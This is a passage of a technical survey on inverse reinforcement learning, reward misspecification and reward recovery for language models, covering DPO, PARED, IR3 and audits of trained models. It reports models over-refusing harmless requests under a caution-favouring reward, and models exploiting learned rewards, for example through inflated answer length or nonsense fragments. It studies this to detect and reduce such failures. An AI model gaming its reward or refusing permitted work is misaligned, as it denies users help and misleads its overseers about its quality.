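Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the habit. One of their reasons is that human biases are very detailed. For example, being reminded of the last digits of their social security number influences what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so choosing a pair requires information that the policy does not contain. These reasons make the conjecture plausible but don't establish how large the difference in complexity is. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable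 pair may be as simple as the habit, but simplicity still doesn't single out the reasonable pair. The problem with the reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the habit. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the pure habit, but allows a person who follows a habit in some states and maximises immediate reward in others.

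### Further assumptions and other evidence

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about planners and rewards that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a small set that would be enough to infer preferences. One example is a limit, set in advance, on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum, which rules out the minimiser.

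Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the program that chose the action would be different, so reading it could reveal which goal she has. This works only if the observer knows what the program's internal variables represent. A variable labelled "probability of winning" may represent something else, and in a human brain the variables aren't labelled at all.

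### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn the planner from those tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

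The demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Of the six demonstrators, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two overvalued immediate rewards in different ways. Each also had a noisy version. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven cells had rewards. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred reward.

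| Method | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
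| Assume optimality, with an exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. However, the network only approximates planning, which made its results worse. With an exact planner, assuming optimality recovered 96 to 99 percent of the reward from four of the five noise-free biased demonstrators, even though none of the five was optimal. It did much worse with most of the noisy demonstrators.

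The network that learned the reward and the planner from scratch illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids, more than any other method, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that a method has correctly separated the reward from the planner.

Irrational behaviour can also reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is optimistic can tell which reward they prefer.

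### Which errors are tolerable

Every behavioural model of a person will be wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a mathematical test. Let f be the observer's model and g the agent's actual one, both of which map rewards to policies. When the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The model f tolerates g if four conditions hold:

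- whenever f(R̂) = g(R), R̂ is close enough to R,
- any two rewards that give the same policy under f are close enough to each other,
- f can produce every policy that g can produce,
- f and g differ for at least one reward.

The second condition means that the observer would succeed if the model were correct. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the model.

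"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average reward unchanged. If f meets the second condition, it tolerates g exactly when the agent behaves as f predicts for a reward altered in one of the harmless ways. The optimal model fails the stricter standard even when it is correct, because optimal behaviour does not show how the agent ranks the other policies.

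Assuming the wrong temperature passes the stricter test. A soft-optimal agent with reward r and temperature τ acts exactly like one with reward r/τ and temperature 1. If the person in the two rooms has temperature 2 and the observer assumes 1, then, apart from shaping, the observer infers (0, 0, 1/2, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1, 0). The halved reward still ranks policies correctly, and the error would matter only if someone compared it with a reward of known size, such as a payment for staying in the cold room.

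A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced it with a distance. For each reward, they find the shortest vector that can be reached without rescaling the reward or changing how it ranks policies, and scale that vector to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two vectors, which equals the sine of half the angle between them. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

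Suppose the person in the two rooms is Boltzmann-rational with temperature 1, but the observer assumes the person is soft-optimal. The angle between the inferred reward and the true one is about 4 degrees, a distance of 0.04. The inferred reward ranks walking back and forth slightly above staying in the cold room, although the person is indifferent between them. It therefore fails the strict test, but the error is unlikely to do much harm.

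### The wrong discount factor or the wrong door

Errors about how far ahead the agent looks can be more serious. Suppose a person earns a reward of 0.3 for staying in the cold room, 1 for staying in the warm room and 0 for walking through the door. The person is very impatient, with γ = 0.2. Staying in the cold room forever gives a discounted return of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, while moving gives 0.2 × 1/0.8 = 0.25, so the person stays.

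An observer knows the rewards for staying in the cold room and for using the door, but wrongly assumes that γ = 1/2. Let x be the reward for staying in the warm room. The observer calculates that staying in the cold room returns 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and that moving returns x, and therefore concludes that x is at most 0.6, when it is 1. With the correct discount factor, the upper bound would have been 1.5.

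A mistake about the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the person does have γ = 1/2, but the door opens only one time in five. Trying it once returns ½(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.44, which is less than 0.6, so the person stays in the cold room. An observer who thinks the door always opens will again conclude that x is at most 0.6.

Noisy behaviour would have been less misleading in this case. If the impatient person were soft-optimal with temperature 1, an observer who assumed γ = 1/2 and correctly anchored both uses of the door at 0 would infer (0.40, 0, 0.90, 0). Under this reward, moving is still the better choice for someone with γ = 1/2.

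Such a good result isn't guaranteed in general. Skalse and Abate proved that, outside trivial environments, neither the Boltzmann-rational nor the soft-optimal model is robust to an error in the discount factor, however small, because shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at one discount factor can change it at another. With potentials of 0 for the cold room and 1 for the warm one, the shaping term at γ = 0.2 is (0, 0.2, −0.8, −1). Adding any multiple of this term leaves the impatient person's behaviour unchanged. But for someone with γ = 1/2, the term lowers the scaled return of moving to the warm room and staying there by 0.3, without affecting the return of staying in the cold room. A large positive multiple therefore makes moving worse than staying in the cold room, and a large negative multiple makes it better.

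The distance between these two rewards is close to 1, so any estimate must be at least about 1/2 away from one of them. A smaller error in γ only means that the multiples must be larger, so a known limit on the size of the rewards again gives some protection. A similar argument applies to a wrong transition function.

### Preferences that change with time

There may be no correct discount factor, because behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has reward −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising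 is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

An observer who assumes optimal behaviour with exponential discounting can explain an unused membership only by supposing that the person does not mind paying for it. Exponential discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, is the only kind under which the passage of time alone never reverses a preference.

Skalse and Abate extended Boltzmann rationality to non-exponential discounting in three ways, because there are several reasonable definitions of the best policy for someone whose preferences change. They found that, even with the correct discount function, the behaviour of such agents generally does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. With exponential discounting, unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational agent would be enough.

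### Agents who are still learning

People may also act against their preferences because they have not yet discovered them. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before finding out they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from such a person, and the answer depends on how the person learns.

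The first assumption is only that the learner's average loss per step, relative to the best fixed choice, shrinks to zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last choice is the best one. If the learner's total relative loss after T steps is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T). But the observer may never learn how much better the best choice is than the others. For every method of estimating the rewards, there is a learner that satisfies the assumption but for which the method's total error grows in proportion to T.

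The second kind of learner chooses films with Boltzmann probabilities based on estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can then count how often the learner chooses each genre and convert the frequencies into rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved bounds on the error of this method, both for single choices and for choices that affect later states.

### Foresight that varies by situation

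Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning horizon depend on the state. Their method extends AIRL, the adversarial method that learns a reward and a policy together. It trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. A separate network sets each policy's weight in each state.

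The data came from 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On maps and traffic scenarios held out from training, the method predicted 64.7 percent of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9 percent for standard AIRL. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 percent. The inferred planning depths also correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsive movement.

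These results support the idea that foresight varies, but they are weaker evidence about the rewards, since nobody knows the participants' true rewards. The shared reward was consistent with the one standard AIRL learned, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the model of planning.

### Raters with biased judgement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from their choices. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

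1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the answers and β, the inverse of the temperature, is the same for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model first estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The new value is then

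β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it.

With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, a choice with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.018 and one with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.982. Starting from equal rewards, three choices with D = 0.9 together affect the reward model less than one with D = 0.1. This matters because Horter and colleagues deliberately made three quarters of the training labels favour the biased answer.

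The researchers used two sets of questions, one of 205 and one of 30,000, designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment, and their performance on unrelated tasks did not fall. The bias detector did not have to be accurate, although the researchers corrected it with 20 labelled examples of each bias. The method assumes that the rater really wants the unbiased answer, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This assumption is easy to accept for questions of probability but harder to accept for questions of taste.

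### Why optimising a wrong reward can help at first

The harm from an inferred reward depends on how strongly someone optimises it. Suppose the observer of the impatient person infers a reward of 0.5 for staying in the warm room, which is within the mistaken limit of 0.6. A machine then uses the inferred reward (0.3, 0, 0.5, 0) to act for a second person, who has the same tastes as the first, (0.3, 0, 1, 0), but is more patient, with γ = 1/2. A soft-optimal machine optimises harder when its temperature is lower.

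| Temperature | Scaled return, inferred reward | Scaled return, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (random choices) | 0.175 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.322 |
| 0.2 | 0.270 | 0.379 |
| 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.373 |
| 0.05 | 0.290 | 0.339 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

At first the machine mainly learns to stay in the warm room once it gets there, which raises both the inferred and the true return. When it almost never leaves the warm room, its occupancy measure is close to the edge of the triangle between A (always staying in the cold room) and B (moving at once and staying in the warm one). Further optimisation then moves the occupancy measure towards A, which raises the inferred return but lowers the true one.

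Karwowski and colleagues traced such falls to the points where the path meets a boundary of the polytope and changes direction. They state the conditions in terms of angles, measured after removing the parts of each reward that do not affect differences in return. The true return is certain to rise at first if the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. It can start to fall at a boundary only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the inferred reward and the perpendicular to the boundary. Here the rewards are 17 degrees apart and the perpendicular lies between them, 6 degrees from the inferred reward, so this condition is met.

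As optimisation continues, the path meets boundaries that are more nearly perpendicular to the inferred reward, so each change of direction is more likely to reduce the true return. This is also why the true return is less likely to fall when the inferred and true rewards are closer together.

If one knows an upper limit on the angle between the inferred and true rewards, one can stop before the true return falls. The machine should stop when the gain in inferred return per unit of distance drops below the length of the inferred reward, again after removing the irrelevant parts, times the sine of that limit. In the two rooms, a limit of 17 degrees gives a threshold of 0.13. Following the steepest path from random behaviour, the machine reaches the edge at (0.43, 0.28, 0.28, 0), where the gain drops to 0.04, so it stops. Its true return there is 0.41, compared with 0.30 if it continued to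 A and a maximum of 0.50.

Stopping early prevented every such fall in 30,400 test runs, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. This loss occurs because the rule protects against the worst reward within the limit. The rule offers no protection if the true angle exceeds that limit.

### Penalising changes in occupancy

Another way to limit the harm is to keep the new policy close to behaviour for which the inferred reward is reasonably accurate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this behaviour the base policy. They assume that the substitute reward and the true one have a positive correlation ρ across the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars that maximise average speed learn to block the slip road onto a highway. Traffic on the highway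 speeds up, while the cars on the slip road wait indefinitely. Average speed is a good measure of traffic flow when people drive normally, because they hardly ever stop like this.

They measure how far a new policy departs from the base policy by the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures,

χ² = Σ d_new(s,a)² / d_base(s,a) − 1.

Let G be the gain in scaled return over the base policy under the true reward and G̃ the gain under the substitute, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. They proved that

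G ≥ (1/ρ) [ G̃ − √((1−ρ²) χ²) ].

This follows from measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The substitute then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average of this error by at most √χ², so any gain in the substitute beyond √(1−ρ²)·√χ² must come from the true reward. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy must be better than the base policy.

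Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but small changes in these probabilities can add up over time. Suppose γ is 0.99 in the two rooms and the base policy leaves the cold room with probability 0.01 at each step and never returns. It spends half its discounted time in the cold room, while a policy that leaves with probability 0.001 spends 91 percent there. The average KL penalty on the action probabilities is only 0.006, but χ² is 0.68. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where slightly lower doses of insulin led to dangerous glucose levels. They proved that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs.

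In practice, they estimate the divergence with a discriminator trained to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs, as in GAIL. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Substitute reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
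| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The penalty on actions prevented the worst failures but barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The penalty on occupancy did better in all four. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to estimate the correlation, although the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

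The choice between occupancy and action probabilities makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. It matters when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect the situations it faces later.

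## Inferring the rewards of language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a choice, so an answer is a trajectory in the same sense as a driver's route.

### Text as a Markov decision process

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual way to treat text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end of the text. The process stops at a special end token, and the whole reward arrives then because it depends on the complete answer. There is no discounting.

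Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the shop opens on Sundays. The chatbot starts with "No" half the time. After "No", it continues with "sorry" with probability 0.4 or "way" with probability 0.2, and stops after either. The answer "No sorry" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and "No way" has probability 0.1.

In the two rooms, the agent can reach the same state many times and by many routes. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so there is only one route to it, and its frequency is the probability of that prefix, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The occupancy measure of a language model therefore determines the probability of every complete answer, whereas that of the two rooms discards the order of events. Without discounting, the entries of the language model's occupancy measure sum to the average number of tokens in an answer rather than to one.

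Because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, any two token rewards that give every complete answer the same total differ only by potential shaping, where the potential of a text is the difference between the two rewards accumulated so far. For example, a reward could add 1 for "No" and subtract 1 for whichever token comes next without changing any answer's total. Behaviour can therefore reveal at most the total reward for a complete answer, not how that total is divided among its tokens.

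Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that every language model is soft-optimal for some token reward, as Cao and colleagues had found for policies in general. The reward is therefore informative only with a further restriction, such as a comparison with an earlier version of the same model.

### From reward to answers and back

Developers often train a model to earn a high reward r(x,y) for its answer y to a prompt x, while penalising it for moving away from a reference model π_ref. This is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. For each prompt, the objective is

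Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

The penalty is β times the KL divergence of π from π_ref. If π_ref were uniform over all answers, the penalty would be an entropy bonus plus a constant, and the trained model would be a soft-optimal agent with temperature β.

To find the best policy, define

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

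r(x,y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π∗(y|x)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π∗, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π∗. The best policy is therefore π∗, and the formula for r is the inverse of the formula for π∗.

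Suppose that after training with β = 0.1, the chatbot says "No sorry" with probability 0.4 and "No way" with probability 0.05. The implied difference in reward is

0.1 × [ln(0.4/0.2) − ln(0.05/0.1)] = 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14.

The polite answer was twice as likely as the rude one before training and is eight times as likely after it, so only the fourfold increase in that ratio is evidence about the reward.

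The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward for every answer to this question would leave the trained chatbot unchanged, so an outsider can infer differences in reward from its answers but not levels. As with any soft-optimal agent, the outsider cannot infer the scale either. This is because, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes, multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number preserves the optimal policy. An outsider who wrongly assumed β = 1 would infer a difference of 1.39.

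### Direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers normally fit a reward model and then use it to train the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the inverse formula to merge the two stages.

Computing Z(x) is impractical because it sums over all possible answers. But a comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Under the usual assumption, a rater prefers the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). Replacing each reward with the inverse formula gives the loss for one comparison,

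−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of this loss. The language model acts as its own reward model, and training needs neither a separate reward network nor new answers from the model.

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Its size is proportional to the probability, under the implied reward, that the rejected answer would be preferred. For the trained chatbot, that probability is 0.47 if the rater prefers "No sorry" and 0.53 if the rater prefers "No way", so the more surprising judgement has slightly more influence.

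In one test, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 chose between their summaries and ones written by people. It chose DPO's summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In another test, models continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

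DPO also scores each token, using β log(π/π_ref) for that token alone. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that at the optimum this score is the token's reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the soft-optimal value. If the first word of an answer determines whether the answer will be good, that word gets the credit, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

### When the implied reward is not the real one

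The inverse formula gives a reward for any two models, however they were produced, but this matches the reward used in training only if training reached the optimum. Suppose the rewards for the chatbot's two answers differ by 0.14, but training stops early, when their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.075. The formula then gives a difference of 0.07. The half-trained chatbot is exactly optimal for this smaller difference, so no one could tell from its answers that training was incomplete.

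Another problem with DPO is that its derivation assumes the model can represent every possible distribution over answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that a real network ends up with the nearest reward it can express, and that which reward is nearest depends on which answers the raters compared.

They give an example with three answers whose true rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The network has one adjustable number, θ, and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely.

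If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to fit them. At β = 10, the probabilities become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so the best answer becomes the least likely and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. This happens even with unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the assumed model exactly. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would have lowered θ. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss to reduce the problem, and their version agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

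### Rewards from demonstrations

Developers also train models on examples of good answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes each token of an example more likely, given the tokens before it. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that this objective, which resembles behavioural cloning, is equivalent to the reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective.

Without its penalty on the rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the same likelihood as maximum entropy IRL and SFT. The state values in its objective cancel exactly for every text demonstration because text has no random transitions, whereas in most environments they cancel only on average.

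SFT therefore produces a Q-function, and *Beyond Imitation* uses it to derive token rewards for further reinforcement learning. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for reasoning steps, points out that developers can combine an explicit reward with others to teach a model new abilities. A reward can also score the model's own answers, whereas SFT trains only on the demonstrator's.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, measured what this adds. Their method, PARED, is a version of GAIL with a deliberately simple discriminator. PARED describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. The discriminator is a logistic classifier that learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the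 logarithm of the probability that an answer is a demonstration, and PARED refits the classifier as the model changes.

Despite the title, the demonstrations came from the AI model GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers for either adults or children. The trained model was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The table shows how often a third model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, ignoring ties.

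| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED alone did worse than SFT, but applying it after SFT improved on SFT alone, using the same prompts and no new demonstrations. Its lead over DPO is less certain, because their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone scored 64.6 percent and SFT 57.9 percent. PARED's advantage over the plain ratings did not hold on a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where reinforcement learning on the ratings after SFT scored 75.9 percent and PARED 61.8 percent.

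The learned reward was also easy to exploit. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting the classifier, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the classifier had learned to associate length with the demonstrations. By the end, it scored the model's answers above the demonstrations about 92 percent of the time, and the win rate after SFT fell to 58.1 percent. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens. The reward that worked therefore changed during training, and it measured how the model still differed from the demonstrator. Like GAIL's reward, it is useful for training but is not a fixed account of what the demonstrator wanted.

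### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also be applied to a finished model to find out what its training rewarded. In three studies, researchers trained small open models on a known reward, then tried to recover that reward by comparing the models' answers from before and after training. Knowing the true reward let them check the result, which an auditor of a commercial model usually could not do.

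The design also prevents such an audit from finding tendencies the model already had. These cancel out, as the polite answer's head start did in the chatbot example, so the recovered reward explains only how training changed the model.

*The Alignment Auditor* trains seven language models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to avoid offensive text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, it pairs a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model with one from the original model, and treats the trained model's as preferred. From these pairs, it infers a posterior distribution over rewards that are weighted sums of text features.

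The recovered reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75 percent of pairs for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77 percent for the one with 8 billion. It was better at classifying single texts, scoring a random harmless text above a random toxic one with probability 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. When the researchers repeated the study with helpfulness as the true reward, the corresponding probability was only 0.70 for both models.

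As a further check, they used the recovered reward to retrain the original 1-billion-parameter model. When the reward was inferred from at least two of the five batches of data, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. Training on the reward from the first batch alone led the model to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. This shows that a reward can classify text reasonably well and still be a bad target for training.

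The researchers also report that updating in five rounds made the posterior much narrower than updating in one, which they interpret as reduced ambiguity. Accuracy on single texts improved with five rounds, but accuracy on pairs was 75.2 percent, compared with 76.0 percent with one round. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in batches or all at once. If both versions used the same data, the extra narrowness must come from the approximation, so it is weak evidence that the result is closer to the truth.

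The posterior was more useful as a warning, because an auditor could use the variance of the reward to flag texts for which the recovered reward is unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance identified the affected texts with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58.

### Learning from the pairs that a reward gets wrong

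Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, also studied models trained against a toxicity classifier. The models had 135 to 410 million parameters, and the study used 20,000 pairs for each model family. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It finds them using either the gap between the two scores or true toxicity labels.

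They compared it with standard maximum margin and maximum entropy IRL. The table shows the maximum entropy versions for the 410-million-parameter model. The distance to the true reward ignores differences in scale and overall level, and a lower distance is better.

| Method | AUC for toxicity | Distance to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
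| Failures found from the score gap | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that was best at classifying texts recovered the reward least accurately in Patel and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as the most faithful. The version with true labels got closer to the true reward, but an auditor who had such labels would already know much of the answer.

They also prove that treating failures more strictly shrinks the set of feasible rewards. In the maximum margin version, this excludes scaled-down versions of a reward but no ranking of answers. The stricter rule requires a larger score gap on the failures, and multiplying all the weights by a large enough number always achieves that. Kim and colleagues avoided the same problem by fixing the total size of the rewards.

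The practical results are more convincing. Retraining a 360-million-parameter model on the recovered reward reduced its toxic answers to about 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward. On 10,000 human-labelled comments, the method was right about 1,001 that standard maximum entropy IRL got wrong, and wrong about 457 that standard maximum entropy IRL got right. The study shows that difficult pairs help to find a reward that works, but it doesn't show that they reveal the reward the model was trained on.

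### Taking a recovered reward apart

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and more varied rewards. They trained the model separately on five published reward models, which score qualities such as helpfulness and safety. To recover each reward, they gave a new network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and taught it to identify the trained model's answer.

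This works because of the inverse formula. Suppose one of the chatbot's two answers came from the trained version and the other from the original. The odds that "No sorry" came from the trained version are (0.4 × 0.1) to (0.05 × 0.2), or 4 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is the difference in reward between the two answers, divided by β. A network that estimates such odds correctly has therefore learned r/β, up to a constant for each prompt.

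With 50,000 sets of answers, the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, depending on the reward model. Both rewards ranked the same answer higher in 84 to 88 percent of pairs. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained models to those trained on the true rewards 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that they were equally good.

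These are the strongest results of the three studies, but copying the trained model did not require an explicit reward. DPO, with the trained model's answers as the preferred ones, had a win rate of 49.6 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for the recovered reward and 38.5 percent for plain imitation. An auditor who could read both models' probabilities could compute the log-ratio for any answer directly. The advantage of *IR3*'s method is that it needs only sampled answers and produces a separate reward network that researchers can examine.

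To examine it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features. Each feature then adds or subtracts a known amount of reward. They looked for features that contributed unusually much to answers known to exploit the reward. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for needless caveats and restatements. For a reward that encouraged excessive caution, they found 19, including ones for stock refusals.

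The contribution of these features distinguished exploitative answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward used in training. Penalising the features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. However, finding the features required a set of known exploitative answers, typically 100 to 500, so the method may miss kinds of exploitation nobody has thought to look for.

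The features also belong to the reward network rather than the language model, so they describe what the model's answers have in common but not how the model produces them. A model that refuses because it has learned to avoid harm and one that refuses because refusals scored well could give the same answers, and the reconstruction would then assign both the same reward. Similarly, an observer could not tell whether Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player calls to win or to flatter an opponent.
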